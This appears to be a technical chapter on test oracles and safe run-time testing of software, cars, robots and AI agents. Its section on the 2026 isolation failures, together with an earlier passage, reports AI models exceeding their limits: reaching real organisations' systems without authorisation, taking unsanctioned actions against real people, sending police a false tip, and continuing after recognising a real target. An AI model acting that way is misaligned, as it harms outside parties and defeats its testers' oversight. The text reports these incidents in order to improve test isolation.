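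In *DeepTest* (2017), Yuchi Tian and colleagues applied this idea to three steering networks from a public competition. They added artificial rain and fog to road images, changed the brightness, or rotated the picture slightly, and expected nearly the same steering angle. Their relation was:

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ × MSE

where θ̂ is the human driver's angle for the original image, θₜ the network's angle for the altered one, and MSE the network's average squared error on unaltered images. The number λ sets the tolerance. With λ = 5, they counted 6,339 violations, then looked through them and judged only 130, or 2%, to be false alarms.

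That count depends heavily on λ. For rain, it falls from 6,133 violations at λ = 1 to 741 at λ = 5 and 63 at λ = 10. Based on the published figures, λ = 5 lets the Chauffeur network differ from the human driver by about 14 degrees, when the largest possible angle is 25. This wide tolerance explains some of the low false-alarm rate and must also let many real errors pass. The number of violations also overstates the number of faults, since 4,112 of the 4,448 violations in fog came from a single network and may have only a few causes.

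The relation also requires a human driver's steering angle for each original image, which a car in service does not have. A run-time version would have to compare the network's two outputs with each other, so it would miss any error that affects both.

*AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to derive relations from German and Californian traffic rules, such as "if a pedestrian appears at the roadside, the car should slow down". It then uses image-editing software to add the pedestrian to a real driving video. Fifteen licensed drivers from outside the project judged 118 pairs of original and altered scenes, and they agreed with the verdicts based on these relations in 66.2% of cases.

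| | Drivers saw a violation | Drivers saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Relation broken | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| Relation satisfied | 19.0% | 36.9% |

The drivers rejected one in three of the reported violations, and the relations failed to flag about two in five of the violations that the drivers saw. In one pair, the software added snow and the network kept its speed. The relation required it to slow down, but drivers considered the speed safe. In another, the software added a red light and the network slowed down without stopping. This satisfied the relation, but drivers considered it a violation. The drivers agreed only moderately with one another, so their judgement is an imperfect standard. Still, a false-alarm share of one third seems a better guide to what a builder should expect than the 2% in *DeepTest*, where the tool's developers decided which alarms were false.

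### A second version as the reference

Testers can also send the same input to two programs and compare the responses. This method, called *differential testing*, requires no rule about the responses. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) describes how the tool DeepXplore used it to test neural networks without a reference answer. While a system is running, the obvious second program is the previous release, or a new release that receives live inputs without acting on them.

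If only one answer can be right, a disagreement between two versions shows that at least one is wrong, but not which. Suppose the old and new versions of FooZon's pricing code each fail on one order in 1,000, and 30% of these failures affect both versions in the same way. Comparing them on a million orders will reveal 700 failures in each version and miss the 300 they share. Half of the 1,400 disagreements will be on orders that the old version got wrong and the new one corrected.

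Deliberate changes also make the old and new versions disagree. If FooZon introduces a discount that applies to 2% of orders, a million orders will produce another 20,000 disagreements unless the testers exclude the discounted orders or add the discount to the old version. Comparison therefore works best for changes that should have no visible effect, such as a move to a faster database.

### Detectors of unusual inputs

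A learned detector can raise an alarm when an input looks unlike the data a network was trained on. It does not examine the response. The assumption is that networks make more mistakes in unfamiliar conditions.

SelfOracle, an early example for cars, came from Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*. It uses an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

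1. Train the autoencoder on images from normal driving, so that it learns to rebuild these well.
2. Measure the reconstruction error of each image, which is the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones.
3. Fit a gamma distribution, a curve for positive quantities with a long upper tail, to the errors from normal driving.
4. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate and set the threshold so that only this share of the curve lies above it.
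5. While the car drives, average the latest errors and raise an alarm if the result exceeds the threshold.

For one of the data sets, the average error was about 0.038. A false-alarm rate of 1% then gives a threshold of about 0.065.

The developers tested SelfOracle in a simulator with three steering networks, on tracks with rain, snow, fog and darkness. SelfOracle had to raise an alarm at least four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the best autoencoder predicted 77% of these failures. It also raised false alarms in 4.6% of the three-second periods in normal conditions and in 11.9% of the safe periods in bad weather. Only 28% of its alarms in bad weather came before a real failure. The paper's introduction reports the 77% with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but the table of results does not support that combination.

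A rate of 4.6% would mean roughly 50 false alarms per hour of ordinary driving. The stricter threshold, set for 1%, reduced false alarms in normal conditions to 0.2% (two or three an hour), but detection fell to 56%.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) explains the main criticism of SelfOracle, that it ignores what happens inside the steering network. SelfOracle and the steering network share only their training images. A network may handle an unfamiliar purple lorry well but make a mistake at an ordinary-looking junction.

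In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) compared a detector of the same type with three alternatives in simulation on Apollo, Baidu's complete driving system. Two were hand-written rules: time to collision, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe distances. The third was their own predictor, trained on recorded drives that included collisions. They set the thresholds for about 5% false alarms. In the table, "detected" is the share of moments in the last three seconds before a collision when the monitor gave a warning, and "correct" is the share of warnings that fell within those three seconds.

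| Monitor | Motorway: detected | Motorway: correct | Junction: detected | Junction: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0% | 0% | 35.0% | 51.3% |
| RSS | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 40.5% |
| SelfOracle-type detector | 11.1% | 5.7% | 23.4% | 32.6% |
| Trained collision predictor | 48.9% | 21.7% | 64.8% | 71.1% |

Cheng and colleagues were testing their own method, and their version of the detector read messages between Apollo's modules instead of camera images, so this is not a direct test of SelfOracle. Still, the gap is large, and examples of failure seem to help a detector far more than examples of normal driving alone, if a builder can obtain them. The developers had a simulator in which a third of the motorway runs and three quarters of the junction runs ended in a collision. Collisions are so rare on real roads that a fleet would provide very few examples, and a much smaller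 share of warnings would be correct.

Studies published in autumn 2026 differ on whether monitors detect failures better by using a network's internal activity. Advani (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, measured how often a monitor gives a failure a higher score than a success, where 50% is chance. For a driving planner, a monitor that used the network's internal activity scored 87%, while one that used only the car's motion, its driving command and the planned path scored 92%. But for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements, *Progress Probes P²* (2026) found that monitors of internal activity performed best overall. A good monitor may therefore still be possible for a builder who has access only to inputs and outputs.

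### Language models as judges

None of these methods can show whether a customer-service agent explained a refund properly, or whether a customer really agreed to a charge. A language model can read the whole conversation and judge this, and it can do so for thousands of tests a day, but it makes mistakes. When language models compare two answers, they often favour the one they read first, so careful testers repeat each comparison with the order reversed. Language models also tend to prefer longer answers and text written by their own kind of model, so a model is a poor judge of answers from a copy of itself.

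In *AgenTest*, Quan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well several automatic oracles agree with people. They tested airline, retail and telecom agents from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which simulated customers talk to an agent that can change bookings and orders. Their system extracts business rules from the agent's instructions and tool descriptions, and asks a language model to add rules such a business would normally have. It then writes each rule as a condition, a request and a required response.

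For example, Alice asks the airline's agent to add a bag to a reservation that belongs to Bob. The agent adds the bag, charges Bob's credit card and reports success. The database now contains an ordinary reservation with one more bag, so a test that examined only the database would pass.

With two language models running the agents, checking only the final state would have missed 60% and 59% of the runs that broke a rule. Only 42% and 37% left the database unchanged. In the others, the agent made a change that would have been correct in a different conversation, such as one where Bob had asked for the bag. An oracle for agents therefore needs the whole record of messages and tool calls.

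AgenTest divides the judging between ordinary code and a language model. Code checks who owns a reservation, which values the agent entered and in what order it acted. The language model judges only what depends on the conversation and must support its verdict with quotations. If code cannot find the quoted words in the record, the verdict remains undecided. In tests with a straightforward customer, code performed 85% of the checks.

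Two of the researchers then reviewed the failures that each oracle reported for agents based on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Oracle | Basis of the verdict | Reported failures | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Final database and a few required actions | 28 | 7 (25%) |
| IntellAgent | A language model's view of the conversation | 200 | 93 (47%) |
| MANTRA | Fixed checks on the sequence of tool calls | 281 | 16 (6%) |
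| AgenTest | Code, with a language model for conversational rules | 195 | 161 (83%) |

IntellAgent and AgenTest used the same language model as judge, so the difference between their results probably has more to do with how precisely the judge's task was defined than with the model's ability. MANTRA's result shows that fixed checks can also be badly wrong. However, its agents received one message instead of a conversation, and the reviewers did not count some of the failures this caused. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the four tools ran different tests and Quan and colleagues were evaluating their own tool.

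AgenTest's verdicts matched the reviewers' in 97.6% of 1,512 runs. Only about 163 of these runs contained a violation, so an oracle that passed every run would have matched the reviewers in 89%. The share of alarms that the reviewers confirmed is more informative. It was 90% in runs where the simulated customers behaved in awkward ways designed to provoke mistakes, but only 50% (19 of 38) in the 504 runs with a straightforward customer, where violations were rarer.

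The rules themselves also caused errors. People judged 88% of the 551 rules correct, but some of the others contradicted the agent's instructions or forbade things that nobody had prohibited, such as delivery to a post-office box. However, about half of the rules that the DeepSeek agents broke (45 of 89) appeared neither in their instructions nor in their tools' descriptions. An oracle that used only written rules would have missed these violations, which included nearly all the cases in which an agent acted on another customer's data.

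### Tests that reject correct answers

Tests written by people can be wrong too, even after careful review. For years, developers compared language models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that people had screened to remove unfair ones. A model has to repair a program, and automatic tests determine whether it succeeded. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

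This percentage does not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose problems that were more likely to have faulty tests. Even if all the other problems were sound, about one in six of the 500 would have a faulty test. A test can reject a correct repair if, for instance, it requires a particular error message that isn't in the problem description. Developers who trusted such failures would try to improve a model whose repairs were already correct.

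When many capable systems fail a test, testers should check the test before blaming the systems. The same applies during operation when a new test fails on every version of a program, including versions that customers have used for months without complaint.

### Why most alarms can be false

An oracle can be right 99% of the time and still produce almost nothing but false alarms. Suppose a system fails in one run out of 10,000. The oracle detects 95% of failures and wrongly reports 1% of good runs. In a million runs:

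- 100 runs fail, and the oracle detects 95 of them.
- 999,900 runs are good, and the oracle reports 9,999 of them as failures.

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, which is 0.94%, or fewer than one in 100. An engineer who spent 15 minutes on each alarm would need about 2,500 hours to find the 95 failures. In general:

share of real alarms = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

where p is the failure rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. When failures are rare, the result depends mostly on how f compares with p. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate here would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

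The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Share of real alarms |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9% |
| The oracle detects every failure | 1.0% |
| The false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.1% | 8.7% |
| A second, independent oracle with the same error rates confirms each alarm | 47% |
| The tests concentrate on situations where one run in 100 fails | 49% |

Improving detection hardly helps. Having a second oracle confirm the first one's verdict helps a great deal, but only if the two make different mistakes, and it lowers overall detection from 95% to 90%. Cheng and colleagues tried a weak form of confirmation, in which a warning counted only if the monitor gave it at three consecutive moments. For the SelfOracle-type detector on the motorway, this reduced the share of collision runs with a warning from 96% to 72%, while the share of correct warnings fell slightly, from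 32% to 30%. The three moments spanned only about a tenth of a second, so whatever caused a false warning at the first was usually still present at the third. Two different methods, such as a rule on tool calls and a language model that reads the conversation, are more likely to make different mistakes.

Search-based testing and AgenTest's awkward customers both concentrate on likely failures, so engineers waste much less time on false alarms.

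Builders can also filter out bad tests before they reach an unreliable judge. *LogicHunter* (2026), which tests software frameworks for building agents, uses ordinary code to discard duplicates and tests that call nonexistent functions. It passes only the remaining failures to a language model for diagnosis.

False alarms also limit what a long series of tests can measure. In the example, the oracle flags 1.0094% of all runs as failures. If the builders know only that its false-alarm rate is between 0.9% and 1.1%, that result could come from a system that never fails or from one that fails 12 times as often as the real one. Counting alarms therefore cannot confirm a failure rate of one in 10,000, however many tests the system runs. Somebody has to examine the alarms, or the oracle has to be far more accurate.

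Before relying on an oracle, builders should measure both of its error rates. They can plant known faults in a copy of the system and count how many the oracle detects, then count its alarms on runs that people have confirmed to be good. By the rule of three, it takes about 30,000 good runs with no alarms to show that the false-alarm rate is below one in 10,000. This is practical for a rule that code evaluates in a millisecond, provided builders can easily obtain runs known to be good. It would take years for a language-model judge, because people must check its verdicts by reading conversations. Such a judge is better suited to sorting failures for human review than to acting alone.

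## Running tests on a live system without causing harm

Even a test with a perfect oracle can do damage. FooZon's test orders, for example, can take the last item in stock from a real customer.

### What a test can disturb

A test order also counts as revenue and may enter the data that the shop's recommendation system learns from. Deleting the order restores the stock but may not correct the recommendations. If 2,000 test baskets contained an umbrella and a torch, FooZon may go on recommending torches to people who buy umbrellas.

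Tests can also send messages to real people. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the company's Claude models submitted forms on real websites when they should not have. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, a model working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The department's systems flagged the tip as spam, and Anthropic did not discover it for more than two months. In another test, the model had instructions to stop before the final submission, but it expected one more confirmation page and submitted the form several times.

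Tests use processor time, memory and battery charge that the system needs for its work. This can cause failures, for example when a customer's payment times out because the server is busy with test orders.

Tests based on real situations can leak private data. A test that starts from a customer's shopping basket may copy her name, address and purchases into a log that many more employees can read than have access to the order database.

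Testing a machine can make it move. Disconnecting the motor prevents this, but then the test checks only the command sent to it. Similarly, if testers disconnect a boiler from its thermostat, they won't find a jammed valve.

Testers can usually restore a record from a backup, and a busy processor recovers when the test ends. But testers cannot undo a sent email, a leaked address or a blow from a robot arm, so they have to prevent these.

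### Testing in a copy of the running program

Murphy, Kaiser and colleagues, in *Quality Assurance of Software Applications using the In Vivo Testing Approach*, run tests inside a copy of the working program. Their tool for Java programs, Invite, works as follows:

1. Developers write tests that should pass whatever state the program is in. For example, if a program adds an item to a set and then removes it, the set should no longer contain the item.
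2. Whenever the program calls the function that adds items, Invite decides at random whether to run the test. An administrator sets the probability.
3. If there is to be a test, Invite copies the whole process, including the current contents of its memory.
4. The test runs in the copy while the original continues its work. Invite then records the result and ends the copy.

Copying a process takes less time and memory than duplicating all of its memory would, because the operating system lets the original and the copy share memory and duplicates only the parts that one of them changes.

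In-vivo testing finds faults that depend on what the program has already done. One version of OSCache, which stores web content for quick reuse, could not delete certain files when its storage was full. A laboratory test that started with empty storage would miss this fault, but an in-vivo test run when the storage was full would detect it.

Murphy and colleagues asked a student who did not know the purpose of the study to write ordinary tests for a version of OSCache with three known faults. The tests all passed. The student then adapted them for Invite in less than an hour, and Invite exposed all three faults within two hours of random use. This is fair evidence that the method works, but the study took place in a laboratory, and the researchers already knew which parts of the program to test.

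They also measured the overhead using 100,000 random operations on OSCache. Only one test could run at a time, on a different processor core from the main program.

| Calls selected for a test | Total time | Added time | Tests run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invite not installed | 1,062 ms | – | – |
| 0% | 1,080 ms | 1.6% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 1,115 ms | 4.9% | 39 |
| 1% | 1,140 ms | 7.3% | 51 |
| 10% | 1,276 ms | 20.1% | 58 |
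| 100% | 1,299 ms | 22.3% | 72 |

For the last row, Murphy and colleagues report 26.6%, but the figure calculated from their own times is 22.3%. At the 0.1% setting, about 100 calls should have triggered a test, but only 39 tests ran because Invite skips a test when the maximum number of tests is already running.

This limit matters more than the percentage of calls. On a machine with four cores, Murphy and colleagues allowed three tests at once, and the added time rose to 33% at the 0.1% setting and 60% at the 100% setting. They give the same baseline time for both machines, so the comparison is rough. They calculate that an overhead of 5% would allow more than three million tests a day. They extrapolate this from a run of 39 tests in 1.1 seconds, which is too short to reveal slower problems, such as copies that gradually use up the memory.

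The copy protects only the program's own memory. A test can still change a real database or send a real message, which Murphy and colleagues call their most critical limitation. Developers can add a clean-up step to restore the database, but it works only if they think of every change. *Field Testing of Software Applications* (2017) criticises in-vivo testing for assuming that its tests do not intrude on normal operation, when ensuring this is the difficult part.

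*A Framework for In-Vivo Testing of Mobile Applications* (2020) describes an alternative in which the test runs inside a transaction, a group of changes that the program can cancel together. When the test ends, the program returns to the state it was in before the test. Groucho, a tool described in *In vivo test and rollback of Java applications as they are* (2023), similarly suspends a Java program, tests it and rolls back the changes. The program can't respond to users while it is suspended, so this method suits a phone app that is idle between taps better than a busy online shop.

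### A separate instance

A second instance of FooZon with its own database protects the live shop's records, but it may still use the same payment company and mail server. Testers can replace these with stand-ins, such as a fake payment service that accepts every card. Tests that use the fake payment service do not charge anyone, but they cannot reveal faults in the connection to the real payment company.

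The second instance also has to resemble the first. If it holds 10,000 orders and the live shop holds 50 million, testers will miss a database search that is slow only with the larger number. Copying the real orders would solve this but expose private data to the testers. They can replace the names and addresses with invented ones, but this might remove the unusual surname that makes the program fail.

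### Fitting tests into a 50-millisecond loop

A control program has less time to spare than a shop. Suppose a robot waiter receives a sensor reading every 50 ms and must respond before the next one, and its control program takes 35 ms. This leaves 15 ms, provided 35 ms is the program's longest running time and not its average. If the engineers keep 5 ms in reserve for delays, they can use 10 ms of each cycle for testing.

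The times in this table are invented but plausible.

| Job | Time | Where it can run |
|---|---|---|
| Check the speed and distance rules | 1 ms | In every cycle |
| Save the reading and the response for later tests | 2 ms | In every cycle |
| Compare the response with that of a simple backup program | 5 ms | In every cycle |
| Run the control program on a test input | 35 ms | In small slices, or on a second processor |
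| Check a camera image with an autoencoder | 40 ms | On a second processor |
| Simulate a walk through the restaurant | 30 s | On a server |

The first three jobs take 8 ms and leave 2 ms for anything else. A test of the control program, run in 2 ms slices, would take 18 cycles, or 0.9 seconds, so its result would arrive much too late to stop a wrong command. The engineers would also have to keep the test's data separate from the robot's own throughout that time, or the robot might react to a simulated guest.

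A second processor avoids the queue, although both processors usually share the same memory and can slow each other down. Murphy and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of the effect. An overhead of 5% would lengthen the control program's 35 ms to about 37 ms, which is acceptable, but at 60% it would take 56 ms and the robot would miss its deadline. These overheads are averages, and a single slow cycle can cause a collision, so engineers need to measure the longest delay while the tests are running.

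### Shadow running and its main gap

*Shadow running* means feeding live inputs to a second version of a system and recording its outputs without acting on them. FooZon could run a new pricing program this way for a week and compare its totals with the current program's, without any customer paying a wrong price because of the test. The shop would have to disconnect the new version from everything it could change, or customers might receive two confirmation emails. Pricing would also need roughly twice the computing power.

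In a car, a person or the current software drives while the new version receives the same camera images and calculates its own commands, which the car does not carry out. Engineers look for disagreements, such as a moment when the driver braked and the new version would not have. The driver may have been wrong, so somebody has to judge each case. But the situations are real, they occur as often as they do in normal traffic, and the new version cannot hurt anyone.

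The main weakness of this method is that the recorded world does not react to the version being tested, so once that version would have acted very differently from the driver, the recording no longer shows what it would have encountered. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, and the new version would have braked at 6 m/s² while the driver kept going at the same speed. After two seconds, the new version would have covered 28 metres instead of 40 and slowed to 8 metres per second. The camera images now come from 12 metres ahead of where the car would have been, and they show traffic passing at the wrong speed.

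Small errors are easy to underestimate for the same reason. If a new version steers half a degree off course at 90 km/h, the car drifts sideways about 22 cm a second and crosses the edge of its lane in less than four seconds. In shadow running, the driver keeps the car in the middle, so the error remains half a degree and looks harmless. A good steering program would correct the drift, but the recordings contain few images from the edge of a lane, so engineers can't tell whether this one would. The tests on fixed images that Ul Haq and colleagues studied have the same weakness.

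Shadow running is therefore good evidence about what a car recognises, but much weaker evidence about how it drives. Detecting a pedestrian in an image does not depend on what the new version would have done next.

Engineers can partly solve this problem by rebuilding the recorded scene in a simulator and letting the new version drive from the moment its commands differ from the recorded ones. Nobody can get hurt, and the car's position now follows from the new version's commands. But if the simulator repeats the recorded movements of the other vehicles, a car following 10 metres behind will hit the new version's car when that car brakes early, even though a real driver would probably have braked too. Engineers therefore have to program the simulated drivers to react, and the test results are only as reliable as the engineers' assumptions about those reactions.

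### Releasing to a small share of users

A new version eventually has to serve real people. In a *canary release*, a company gives it to a small group first and watches for problems. FooZon handles 100,000 requests a day, or about 69 a minute. If a new version fails on every request and engineers withdraw it after five minutes, a full release causes about 350 failures, while a release to 1% of customers causes three or four.

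The small group also makes rarer faults harder to find. At 1,000 requests a day, it takes three days to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one request in 1,000. Giving the new version to 10% of customers instead of 1% shortens this to about seven hours, but exposes ten times as many people to any other faults.

A canary release limits how many people a faulty version can harm, but it doesn't protect those who receive that version. A faulty update to car brakes, for example, would affect far too many cars even if it went to only 1% of the fleet. A canary release also doesn't contain damage that spreads, such as when the new version writes corrupted records into a database that every customer uses.

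### Netflix's automated experiments

Chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately cause faults in a live system, uses the same kind of split. Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019), in *Automating chaos experiments in production*, describe the platform that one to four engineers built at Netflix over about three years. In their main example, the engineers want to know if people can still watch videos when the bookmarks service fails. This service stores the point at which each viewer stopped watching, which is convenient but not essential. The platform carries out the experiment in these steps:

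1. Create two small copies of the group of servers that calls the bookmarks service. The original group has 180 servers, and each copy has two.
2. Choose 1% of active users at random as a control group and another 1% as an experiment group. Send each group's requests to its own copy.
3. Make calls to the bookmarks service fail for the experiment group only.
4. Compare the number of videos that start successfully in the two groups, as well as errors, delays and processor use.
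5. Restore the normal routing and remove the copies.

Giving the control group its own two servers makes the comparison fair. If its requests went to the original 180, a difference might come from the size of the server group and not from the missing bookmarks.

The platform stops an experiment early if it detects too much harm to customers. Netflix's ordinary measurements are typically five minutes old, so a separate program counts successful and failed video starts and reports them every second. Experiments also run only on weekdays between nine and five, when engineers are at work to respond. Together, the experiments running at any one time may affect at most 5% of the traffic in each of Netflix's three server regions, and none may run while engineers are moving traffic away from a region with problems.

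At first, engineers had to define their own experiments, and few teams did so regularly. Basiri and colleagues then built a program, Monocle, that finds the connections between services and generates up to three experiments for each connection. These can make the connection fail, delay its responses to just under the time limit, or delay them to just over it. Monocle ranks the experiments by a formula that favours heavily used connections. It leaves out any that look unsafe, such as those on connections without a *fallback*, a simpler response used when the normal one is unavailable. For a row of personal recommendations, the fallback might be a list of popular films.

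The experiments revealed several time limits that were set incorrectly and some services that were more important to the business than their owners had thought. In one experiment, Monocle delayed a service's responses by about 0.9 seconds. By default, the calling program has ten threads for such requests. If each request takes that long, all ten threads can handle only 11 requests a second. The program rejected the rest and used its fallback, even though the delay was within the time limit. The engineers solved the problem by lowering the time limit, so that threads would stop waiting sooner and become available again.

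Basiri and colleagues give examples but don't report how many faults the platform found or outages it prevented. They acknowledge that it could simulate only one type of error at each point, and that one service passed its experiment but later caused an incident when none of its servers appeared in the directory that other services use to find them. The platform can also overlook small groups of users. If a television brand accounts for 0.2% of viewing and stops working completely, successful starts fall by only 0.2%.

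Counting errors instead of successes would make such a group more visible, but a single device that fails repeatedly can then look like a serious problem. The team therefore had to substantially raise the error threshold for stopping an experiment. Engineers also had to check each apparent weakness by hand, which they found slow and tedious.

*LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (2025) explains that existing tools could already run experiments and analyse the results, but people still had to decide what the system should withstand, plan the experiment and improve the system afterwards. *ChaosEater* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajiri, 2025) presents a tool of the same name that divides these jobs into small steps and assigns each to a language model. Its developers tried it on small and large systems that run on Kubernetes, software for managing programs across many servers.

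Case studies like these can show that the whole cycle can be automated, but not how often a language model would choose a harmful fault on a service with real customers. Netflix's limits on traffic, hours and customer harm would be a sensible precaution, since they work the same way whether a person or a model chose the fault.

### The isolation failures of 2026

In 2026, several tests of AI models reached real organisations by mistake. The tests measured how well the models could break into simulated computer networks. The models were not in ordinary service, but the testers depended on the same kinds of isolation as tests on live systems do. An AI agent is harder to isolate than a pricing program because it tries many routes to its goal.

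In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that models in six of these runs had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation and gave the model access to several hundred rows of production data.

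These models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the environment's supplier had left the machines connected. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access. Anthropic concluded that checking every connection beforehand and watching the logs during the runs would have exposed the mistake sooner. The two organisations it managed to contact had not noticed anything.

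Searching the records afterwards was not fully reliable either. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had deliberately allowed internet access so that models could download the tools they needed. In August, AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that in 10 of 122 runs, models had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the other two. AISI found no resulting harm, but this was partly luck, because a person outside the institute recognised the most serious attempt and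 refused to approve it.

AISI names several causes. The task was difficult, and in some runs faulty instructions made it appear impossible by the intended route. Nobody had told the models not to involve outsiders. AISI had also accepted the risk of open internet access when models were less capable and had not reconsidered it soon enough. It contained the incident within about an hour of the first alert, but the actions had begun three days earlier, and AISI had no monitor on the runs themselves.

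A short trial might not have given a warning. If 8% of runs go wrong, there is a 43% chance that ten trial runs will all look normal.

The incidents also show that testers can't rely on a model to recognise where a test ends. In Anthropic's July cases, one model realised that it had reached a real system and continued, another reached the same conclusion but then rejected it, and only the newest stopped. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated AISI's test in a simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without valid justification, that the people it targeted were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

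Both organisations have since restricted internet access. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. AISI is also introducing monitors that can block an action during a test, and checks that each task can be solved as intended. These measures make the tests somewhat less realistic, as FooZon's false payment service does, but without them people outside the tests would bear the risk.

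A builder can also test the isolation. Before each series of tests, a harmless program in the test environment can try to contact an outside address, write to the live database and send an email to the builder's own account. The tests should start only if all three attempts fail.

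## What to do when a test fails

When a run-time test fails, the system can raise an alarm, switch to a simpler behaviour or stop, and engineers can repair the fault later. The time left before harm would occur mainly determines which of these responses can still prevent it.

### Reaction time

A truck at 80 km/h covers 22 metres every second. In his 2018 talk on platooning, Fehlmann gives 22 metres as the distance for a two-second reaction at that speed, and 5.5 metres for a half-second reaction. The correct distances are double, 44 and 11 metres. A truck following at 5.5 metres would have only a quarter of a second to react.

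If two trucks brake equally hard, the one behind needs a gap as long as the distance it travels before its brakes start to work. An 11-metre gap therefore allows half a second for all three stages. The times below are invented but plausible.

| Stage | What happens | Time | Distance at 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A radio message or radar reading shows that the truck in front is braking | 0.10 s | 2.2 m |
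| Decision | The software checks the reading and chooses to brake | 0.05 s | 1.1 m |
| Action | Pressure builds up in the brakes | 0.30 s | 6.7 m |
| Total | | 0.45 s | 10.0 m |

This leaves 0.05 seconds for anything else. If the software also ran a 0.2-second test, the truck would need a gap of 14.4 metres and would hit the truck in front. A faster computer would help only a little, because the brakes account for two thirds of the delay.

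In Fehlmann's design, a truck that leaves the platoon in an emergency passes control either to its driver or to its own automatic control. At a gap of 11 metres, only the automatic control is fast enough, because a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react would cover 33 metres in that time. The driver could take over once the gap has widened, but Fehlmann's map of the disconnection has no step for widening it.

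How quickly a test must produce a result depends on the decision it informs. Suppose a test takes three seconds to show that a truck's brakes are weak. During emergency braking, the truck could travel up to 67 metres in that time, so the result could only help a mechanic prepare it for the next trip. But if the truck is still waiting to join a platoon, the result arrives in time to keep it out. Builders can therefore gain time by testing a dangerous situation before the system enters it.

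### A simple controller in reserve

For decisions that cannot wait, engineers often use the Simplex architecture. It combines a complex controller, which performs well but nobody can fully verify, with a simple controller that engineers trust. A switch selects which one controls the machine. Crenshaw (2008) traces the architecture to Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Simplex is the best-known of a family of methods that check a controller's commands during operation and change them when necessary. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) call this family *runtime assurance* in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*.

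The switch has to act while the simple controller can still prevent an accident. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as *admissible* if it breaks no safety rule at that moment, and as *recoverable* if the simple controller, starting from there, can keep the system within the rules from then on. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 mph. Its state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but not recoverable because no brakes could stop it in time.

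For a truck approaching a stationary obstacle, the *recoverable region* contains every state in which the truck has enough room to stop:

d ≥ vτ + v² / 2a

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, τ the delay before the brakes take hold, and a the deceleration. Suppose the truck is moving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 5 m/s². It needs 6 + 40 = 46 metres to stop. Ten times a second, the switch follows these steps:

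1. Receive a command from the complex controller.
2. Predict where the truck will be and how fast it will be moving after 0.1 seconds if it carries out the command.
3. If that state is recoverable, pass the command on.
4. Otherwise, let the simple controller brake.

Suppose the complex controller has failed to recognise the obstacle and keeps commanding the same speed.

| Distance now | Predicted distance | Distance needed | Result |
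|---|---|---|---|
| 51 m | 49 m | 46 m | Keep going |
| 49 m | 47 m | 46 m | Keep going |
| 47 m | 45 m | 46 m | Brake |

The truck stops one metre from the obstacle. The switch works regardless of why the complex controller failed, and the same check would work with any other controller. However, the deceleration used in the check has to be right. If the road were slippery and the truck could brake at only 4 m/s², it would hit the obstacle at about 31 km/h. Engineers therefore usually make the switch act earlier than the formula requires.

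One formula is enough to describe the recoverable region for this truck, but the region for an aircraft among mountains is much harder to describe. Engineers can calculate part of the region beforehand, which makes the check fast but often leaves out many safe states. They can also have the computer simulate the simple controller's manoeuvre during operation and check that it ends in a safe state, such as standing still. This works better in new surroundings, but it takes more computing time, and the predictions become less accurate further into the future. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still treats the description of this region as the main constraint on safe switching.

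In the simulated version, the backup controller does not have to find a new safe manoeuvre every time, provided the computer always keeps the last one it found. When the backup fails to find a new one, the vehicle can carry out the stored manoeuvre. Even the backup can therefore be a program nobody has verified, as long as something reliable checks its proposals.

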